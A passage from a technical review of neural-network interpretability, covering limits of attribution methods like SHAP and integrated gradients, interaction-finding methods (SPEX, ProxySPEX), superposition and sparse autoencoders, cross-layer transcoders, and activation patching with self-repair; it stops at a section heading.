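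A single feature is enough to show the construction. Let its value be 1 and its baseline 0, and suppose someone wants to know how the output responds between 0.75 and 1.25. Three models start from an output of 0 at the baseline:

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.75 | Slope above 0.75 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 5/3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 4/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

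All three get the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so adjusting the slope between the baseline and the neighbourhood can produce any score without changing the local behaviour. The output can therefore be flat or falling when the score is positive, and can still be sensitive to the feature when the score is zero.

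The phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a person has to decide between "rising" and "falling" from the score alone, and answers "falling" with probability p on seeing a score of 1. The person is then right about the rising model with probability 1 − p and about the falling model with probability p. These add up to 1 for any p, and a biased coin would do equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity and sensitivity as the success rates on the hardest model of each type, and the theorem states that

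specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This is a worst-case guarantee. A test could be right for 99% of the networks people train and still satisfy the inequality, because the class contains a pair of models on which it fails. The inequality therefore doesn't mean that a positive score is right only half the time for the networks people train.

They also proved bounds on how often the attribution score and the slope have opposite signs across random functions. For example, let f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline distribution that has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. Completeness makes the score a/4 − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The signs disagree when a lies between ½ and 4, which happens 31% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. In the general result, which covers other powers and other baselines of this kind, the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time.

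The theorem concerns what the scores from integrated gradients and SHAP fail to reveal. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity (integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions), so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### The proof needs richness, not depth

The falling model in the table is a network with one hidden layer and two neurons:

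f(x) = (5/3)·ReLU(x) − (8/3)·ReLU(x − ¾)

To handle more features, the proof adds up separate functions, one per feature, so the inputs never interact. The theorem therefore does not depend on interaction, which caused the disagreements in the earlier one-neuron example. Here every complete and linear rule gives the same score. That score correctly measures the change from the baseline, but it is an error to use it to answer a question about a different change.

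The theorem even covers models that are easy to read, such as one made of a piecewise linear curve for each feature. Anyone could see from a feature's curve whether the output rises near a given value, but not from a single number taken from that curve.

The construction also requires values between the baseline and the neighbourhood, and a feature with only two values has none. If a word is either present or masked and doesn't interact with other words, its score is exactly the effect of masking it. Scores for two-valued features can be misleading only when the features interact. For example, suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

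This distinction matters for one of the applications that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Because each criterion either applies or doesn't, this inference is sound if the criteria act independently, but it is unsafe if they interact.

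### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the bad cases, using five tabular datasets, on topics such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its full range in either direction, which gave them the true answers to two questions: whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it (recourse), and whether the output varies unusually strongly with the feature (sensitivity).

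SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are simpler local methods, sometimes did much better. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs at randomly altered copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

The results confirm that the problem isn't confined to artificial functions. But both questions are about small changes, which favours local methods, and neither covers what would happen if the feature moved to its baseline. The image results are also less informative than the others, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly has very little effect on a classifier. In some of the smallest ranges the researchers tried, the computed output didn't change at all.

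### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simple way around their theorem, which is to define the question exactly and then run the model enough times to answer it. For example, one can test whether a loan model's output rises with income by feeding it a few slightly different incomes.

They give a guarantee for the sensitivity question under one extra assumption, that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. Suppose a feature varies over a range of width δ, and the output either stays constant or changes by at least ε somewhere in the range. The limit L means that a change of size ε can't be an infinitely narrow spike, so random samples have a reasonable chance of landing on it. With n samples, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

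1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each sample has a 40% chance of landing on the change, so five samples find it with a probability of 92%. The formula applies to a response in the middle of the range. A response at the edge covers half as much of the range, so 11 samples are needed to exceed 90%.

The cost grows quickly when the question is about several features changing together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. This agrees with multiplying the 40% chance by itself once per feature, and the same calculation gives the other figures here:

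| Features changed together | Runs needed if L = 1 | Runs needed if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 57 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 210 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 784 (a digit image) | 2 × 10³¹² | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹⁶ |

Direct querying thus works well for a specific question about one or a few features. It can't search for unknown combinations among hundreds of features, and L is usually unknown for a large network. It also doesn't remove the baseline problem, because a wide range or an unusual combination can still take the input outside the training data.

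### Finding the few interactions that matter

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features because, in the worst case, any group of features might matter. If only a few groups matter, a method can find them with far fewer runs.

*SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), does this with a Fourier transform for on/off features. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is masked. Any function of n such features can then be written with one coefficient F(T) for every set T of features:

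f = Σ_T F(T) · ∏_{i∈T} sᵢ

For the study-room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, with b, d and l for the three signs, this gives

f = 1.75 + 1.75b + 0.25(d + l + bd + bl + dl + bdl)

Each feature's Shapley value can be computed from the coefficients by dividing the coefficient of every odd-sized set that contains the feature by the set's size, adding the results and doubling the total. The lamp's value is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25/3) = ⅔, as before.

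The original formula has two terms, but the Fourier version needs all eight coefficients, so whether a function counts as sparse depends on how one writes it. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier version because small errors in the measured outputs cause only small errors in its coefficients. An earlier algorithm that searched directly for product terms failed in practice because it amplified such errors.

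SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the model on structured groups of masks. The structure sorts the coefficients into a few hundred bins, and each bin gives the sum of the coefficients in it. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain features switched in every mask. This flips the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, which tolerates some wrong signs.
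3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks again, because a bin that held two large coefficients may now hold one.

Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 features, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. With 100 features there are about 79 million sets of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output on random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature a single score. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its most important three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. They also applied SPEX to a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed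 the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor. It uses the observation that when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. Among the top interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature were also in the top group. Decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' full accuracy on reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images. Predictions were about 15% to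 25% more faithful than those of the LASSO, a linear regression with one score per feature.

The method is weaker when interactions lack this structure. For example, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present has only one coefficient besides the constant, and it is for the pair. Neither feature has a coefficient of its own that would lead the trees to the pair.

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX for component attribution, treating the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features that can be switched off. They removed heads from groups of three layers and measured accuracy on history questions. Removing the heads ProxySPEX chose preserved more accuracy than removing those chosen by the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the effect in the last layers than in the first,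 so a separate score for each head is least adequate late in the network.

Several papers support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input with very little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled the interactions from 20 inputs for each model and dataset and found that most were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found the same pattern in models including LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It also cites theoretical conditions for sparsity, including that the network doesn't rely on interactions among very many input variables.

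Even 3% of all subsets can be a large number of interactions. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so 3% is about 31 interactions, about three times the number of features. With 20 features, 3% is more than 31,000. The Berkeley group that developed SPEX and ProxySPEX concedes that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

The baseline problem also affects the faithfulness figures. A random mask hides about half the words, and for a review of several hundred words it almost never hides fewer than 40%. High faithfulness therefore means that the coefficients predict how the model responds to texts with about half their words missing. Another test by Butler and colleagues is more relevant to the original text. It used each method to select a limited number of words whose removal would change the output most. Removing the words selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more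 than removing those selected with the LASSO.

### Equally good models with different explanations

All of these methods explain one trained model. A separate difficulty is that training could have produced another model that performs equally well but works differently. This is called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, apply it to features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider rankings of features by overall importance and prove that no ranking can have three properties at once:

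- It is faithful, so it matches the importance of the features in the model.
- It is stable, so retraining doesn't change it.
- It is complete, which in their usage means that it ranks every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models y = x₁ and y = x₂ then make identical predictions on the data, but the first uses only x₁ and the second only x₂. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it can't be stable. If the ranking is the same for both models, it is either wrong about one of them or incomplete because it ties the two features. Both models are linear and have exact scores, so mixing, interaction and depth don't cause the problem.

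The proof assumes that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Their remedy, DASH, averages the SHAP importances of many separately trained models. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons flip and features with equal roles are tied.

The work is a preprint by three independent researchers, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The central argument is only a few lines long, short enough to check by hand. The researchers also verified it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The 68% figure comes from their own survey and needs independent confirmation. Their more detailed formulas depend on assumptions about how models are trained, and Lean can't test those assumptions. For boosted trees, for example, they verified a formula for how strongly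 one of two correlated features dominates, but then had to add a correction factor to fit their experiments. They also wrongly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

Whether instability matters depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that has refused a loan has to explain the model it used, and an accurate attribution for that model remains accurate even if retraining would have produced a different model. Averaging attributions over 25 models would describe a group of models that didn't make the decision. But if the bank wants to know whether income or debt better predicts default, a ranking from one model may reflect little more than the random start of its training.

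## Features spread over many neurons and layers

Input attribution has ready-made units, such as pixels and tokens. For component attribution, researchers have to choose the units, and the obvious choice is the neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions some neurons that suit this role, such as the ones in an early image network that respond to curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so even an accurate score for one of them is ambiguous. In large language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

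Superposition is a proposed explanation for why features spread over many neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that represents each feature by a direction can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some overlap.

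### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network in which they knew all the features. Its input is a list x₁, …, xₙ, where each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m hidden values and tries to recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model stores feature i along the direction Wᵢ, which is column i of W. It recovers the features using the transpose of W, so the value for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is the dot product of Wᵢ and h. Training minimises the squared error of x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

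Without the ReLU, the model stores the m most important features and drops the rest. The loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a linear model, the overlap from an extra feature always raises the second sum by at least as much as the feature lowers the first. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative values to zero, so a negative overlap adds no error while only one feature is active.

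In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one hidden value, h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h indicates the first feature, and a negative h indicates the second. If both features equal 1, they cancel and the network detects neither, so this scheme works well only when the features rarely occur together. In an experiment with five features of unequal importance and two hidden values, the model stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

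### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are exactly 72° apart. (The trained pentagons lie slightly off the unit circle.) The dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbouring directions and cos 144° = −0.809 for non-neighbouring ones. The table gives the readings after the ReLU, with no bias.

| Features active at 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
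|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its two neighbours get false readings of 0.309. A negative bias can remove them, but it also distorts feature 1's own reading. With directions of length 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature at 1 reads 1 and its neighbours read 0, but a lone feature at 0.5 reads only 0.28. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this shrinkage as the drawback of suppressing interference.

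When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active, each reading is 1.309, and 0.309 of that (24%) comes from the other feature. An attribution that credited feature 1 with its whole reading would overstate its contribution by 0.309.

The last row is worse because feature 2 has the largest reading even though it is absent and features 1 and 3 are active. Feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.618, would produce exactly the same hidden state, so no method that uses only this state can distinguish the two cases.

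Sparsity makes these collisions rare. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, two or more are active in only 10% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 84%.

The hidden values are poor units for attribution. If feature 1 lies along the axis of the first hidden value, the five features contribute to that value with strengths 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Rotating the pentagon would change these numbers without changing any output. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, and the residual stream of a transformer is another example. The neurons in a feed-forward block do form a privileged basis, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

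They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. A feature in an opposite pair has Dᵢ = ½, one in a triangle ⅔ and one in a tetrahedron ¾. In models trained with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden values, Dᵢ clustered at values like these. Features that often occurred together tended to lie at right angles, while features that never did tended to point in opposite directions. If a model had no room for two correlated features, it sometimes stored only their sum.

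Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neat geometry was a quirk of the toy model. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features in real networks have a more complicated shape than a single direction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, for certain families of tasks, a network also needs more width to compute the results than a layer needs to store them.

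### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the feature directions in a finished model. Researchers record the hidden states h at one place in the model and train a small second network to reproduce them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each value zⱼ is called a latent. The encoder weights determine when a latent is active, and column j of the decoder matrix, dⱼ, gives its direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where the second term keeps most latents at zero by penalising activity. The TopK variant instead keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. There are usually many times more latents than hidden values.

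For the pentagon, an ideal autoencoder would have one latent for each of the five directions and would represent each state using the combination with the lowest total activity. When features 1 and 2 produce the state, that combination has both at a strength of 1, so the 24% error disappears. When features 1 and 3 produce the state, the autoencoder would wrongly give feature 2 at a strength of 0.618, because this is lower than the correct total of 2. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, indicate that the active features can often be recovered in larger spaces when there are few of them.

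Latents can receive exact scores for a linear step. Let ε = h − ĥ be the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and let w be the column of the final matrix for one token. If h is the final state and the normalisation scale is held fixed, the token's logit is

h·w = Σⱼ zⱼ(dⱼ·w) + b_dec·w + ε·w

The scores add up to the logit only if ε's contribution is included, and that contribution is neither labeled nor broken down further. Even a small ε can have a large effect on the logit if it points along w, so good average reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the error is unimportant for a particular output.

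### Features that span several layers

Each layer's update stays in the residual stream, so ten autoencoders trained separately at ten layers may learn ten latents for one feature. Several layers may also each add part of a feature. A crosscoder addresses both cases by learning one set of latents shared across several layers. Its encoder takes the states at all of these layers as input, and each latent has a separate output direction for every layer.

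Autoencoders and crosscoders describe the states but not the computation between them. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward block by predicting the block's output from its input through sparse latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer model, this requires 171 decoder matrices instead of 18.

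*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to draw attribution graphs for an 18-layer language model. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, keeping the recorded values fixed.
3. At every token and layer, add an error node that supplies exactly what the transcoder got wrong.

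When the attention weights and scales are fixed, the input to each latent's activation function is a weighted sum of earlier latents, token embeddings, error nodes and constants. Each connection in the graph therefore has an exact score, as in a linear model. The *circuit-tracer* software package computes these direct effects on every latent and output logit. It also lets users set latents to chosen values and see how the output changes.

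The exactness applies to the sums in this modified model. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one token rather than another, a gap shared by some relevance propagation rules. Error nodes affect later nodes, but the graph does not show what produces them, so causes cannot be traced back past an error node. Error nodes also make the modified model match the original on the chosen prompt by construction. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give a perfect match, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of the feed-forward blocks.

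A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce the layers' outputs without reproducing the steps that computed them. Suppose that in the original model, feature A in layer 1 activates B in layer 2, which activates C in layer 3. The transcoder can use A's latent to write the outputs of all three layers directly. This needs one active latent instead of three, so the sparsity penalty favours it, and the graph shows a single step from A to the output. But in the original model, switching off B would also switch off C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model of true-or-false variables with a known circuit. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

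### Different seeds, different features

If autoencoders recovered the model's own variables, training one twice should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two autoencoders to make each pair as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

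A single autoencoder training run misses some features that a person would recognise. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feed-forward block in the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

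Larger autoencoders shared fewer latents with each other, and those trained for longer shared more. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty also shared more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the latents are a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states rather than a list of features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unstable latents do. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. A typical latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents were near one extreme or the other, appearing in nearly every run or in almost none. (The two papers used different models, layers and matching criteria, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.)

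Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used this ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents also referred more often to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents.

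Although the individual unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the space each time. The autoencoders seem to divide this shared region differently, just as two people can describe positions on the same flat map using differently rotated axes, neither of which is the true set. A score for the whole region may therefore be more reproducible than scores for the latents within it.

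### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data. They generated states with 100 values from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained each autoencoder with the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three kinds recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce the states fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

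They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. A frozen decoder kept its random directions throughout training, and a frozen encoder kept the random patterns that determine when latents are active. A soft-frozen decoder let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. The causal editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

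| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

One test measured how well a language model could describe the latents and predict from the description when they would be active. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Another test looked for the single latent that best identified a concept such as sentiment, and at one sparsity setting the fully trained and frozen decoders both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

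The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional states, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen latents could still learn a lot. Their results show that latents can score well without moving far from where they started, although the fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. They didn't test transcoders or crosscoders.

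### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers who use autoencoders to find a model's features assume that the model contains an orderly set of them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that ordinary training produces such a set. In their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. Ideally, a network would have one mechanism for each concept and keep different concepts separate.

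Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose which to use as parents, and the software mutated the parents' networks. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network as an equivalent one with standard layers. They then trained a copy with random starting weights to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two images look identical.

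The evolved and trained networks differ internally. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so its complete behaviour can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output. Changing selected single weights in the evolved network widens the mouth or closes an eye, while similar changes to the trained network distort the whole picture. Comparisons using images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

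Input attribution gives the two skull networks almost the same scores, as with the earlier pair of linear networks that compute the same function. Component attribution scores parts with recognisable roles in one network and fragments in the other.

Kumar and colleagues tested some alternative explanations for the disorder. Networks with only ReLU neurons also looked disordered. Rotating each layer's values to their main directions of variation helped only slightly, and changing weights along random directions still distorted the trained network's skull image. However, in these last two tests they didn't look for more features than the layer has neurons, so the results don't rule out orderly features in superposition.

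The cause is also uncertain. The evolved networks grew gradually from simple ones, guided by people who liked symmetry, while the trained network had a fixed size and a single target. When an earlier experiment used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues accept that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem.

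### From skulls to large models

The evidence for large models is much less direct. It comes from their behaviour, which can't by itself show whether their arithmetic is fractured or unified. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence of fractured arithmetic, but a single adding mechanism could fail in the same way if it received worse information about the animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but that doesn't prove that its arithmetic is unified, because the trained skull network also gives the right output everywhere without being unified.

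Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal workings. A transformer trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules about particular squares, and a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for numbers of roughly that size. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they cover only a few narrow tasks.

They also suggest that superposition is likely a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry, but the toy model shows that it needn't be. Each of the five features in the pentagon has exactly one direction, so nothing is fractured. The features overlap only because two dimensions can't hold five features at right angles.

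*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests for something close to fracture in larger image networks. The number three can appear as a handwritten digit, three objects or three raised fingers. In models trained only to assign labels, a concept had a consistent direction within each setting but not across settings. Models like CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, came closer to having a single direction for all of them. How fragmented a concept is seems to depend on what the network learns from.

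This is also evidence that gradient descent can produce usable structure, even if not every part of a network is orderly. Elhage and colleagues list older examples, such as word embeddings in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", and similar neurons that appear in separately trained networks. The stable latents in GPT-2 are further evidence, because they recur across independent training runs and removing them harms the model's predictions.

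### Whether larger models are easier to read

The toy model suggests that extra width alone won't give every feature its own neuron while many features remain unstored. Doubling the number of hidden values roughly doubled the number of features the network stored, so each feature still had about the same fraction of a dimension. At the pentagon's density, 30 hidden values hold 75 features and 60 hold 150, with just as much overlap.

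Measurements on real models don't isolate the effect of model size. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between autoencoders for Llama 3 8B than for smaller models, but the Llama autoencoders also had more latents, which by itself reduces agreement. They measured how reproducible the latents are, not how easily a person can interpret them.

Madsen and colleagues report the opposite trend over a thousandfold range of training compute. With more compute, their models predicted human-named concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction passed through those concepts. But these models were trained with a concept layer, and Guide Labs measured interpretability in its own way, so the trend may not hold for models trained in the usual way.

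## Switching off components: redundancy and rival circuits

Whatever units researchers choose, whether neurons, attention heads or an autoencoder's latents, they usually find out what a unit does by changing its value while the model runs. This technique is activation patching, and Ferrando and colleagues describe its main variants. The basic procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the output, such as the logit of the answer.
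2. Choose a component and a replacement for its output.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again, insert the replacement at that component, and recompute everything after it.
4. Compare the two outputs.

In one example, patching in a feed-forward block's output from a different prompt changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Ablation is patching that aims to remove a component's information. The replacement can be all zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, its output on one other prompt (a resample ablation), or its output when the input contains noise. Zeros and noise can put the model in states that ordinary text never produces, so they often fail the validity condition for faithfulness.

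Patching can either damage one part of an intact run ("noising") or restore one part of a damaged run ("denoising").

### Two parts that do the same job

Occlusion gives both inputs of a maximum a score of zero when they are equal, and ablation has the same problem with components. If a model computes y = max(a, b) from two components that both output 1, ablating either one alone leaves y at 1, so both components get a score of zero.

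The function min(a, b) has the opposite problem, because the output needs both parts:

| Effect on the output when a = b = 1 | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a alone, or b alone | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Start with neither and restore one | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Noising one part at a time shows no effect if either of two parts can produce the output alone, and counts the output twice if both are needed. Denoising does the reverse. A score of zero from ablating a single part therefore means only that the model can do without that part while the other is present. Testing pairs would reveal this redundancy, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, and a third copy of the same part would hide the effect again.

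Both patterns seem to occur in real models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The researchers separately ablated the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the group those heads belonged to, and the whole group. They describe GPT-2 Medium and Large as extreme cases of compensation. In four models where the five heads did matter by themselves, the effect of removing the five plus the effect of removing the rest was well over the effect of removing the whole group.

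*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal pushes a model's output into a chosen class of impairment. Of the 54 sets it found, 50 had at least two heads, and removing any one head from those 50 was not enough to cause the impairment. The search partly guarantees this result, because it added heads only when no single one sufficed. Restoring the removed heads was a more informative test. With a set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 items correctly. Restoring the best single head raised the median to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8.

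### Direct and total effects

A component's direct contribution to the logits leaves out its influence on later components, so researchers distinguish two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is the change when all later components recompute their values. Path patching measures effects along chosen routes by replacing a component's output only in the input to particular later components.

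A transformer-like network could compute the maximum by addition:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

In a simple example, one component adds a value a to the output, and a later one adds any amount by which b exceeds a. When a and b are both 1, the components directly contribute 1 and 0. Removing the first component raises the second one's contribution from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1. The first component therefore has a direct effect of 1 but a total effect of 0. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

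Self-repair can also occur when a later component was already cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

The two cases affect attribution differently. In the first, a component that supplied the whole output has a total effect of zero, so the measurement misses its contribution. In the second, the small total effect fairly describes the early component's net contribution, because the intact model got only 0.3x from it.

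### The Hydra effect

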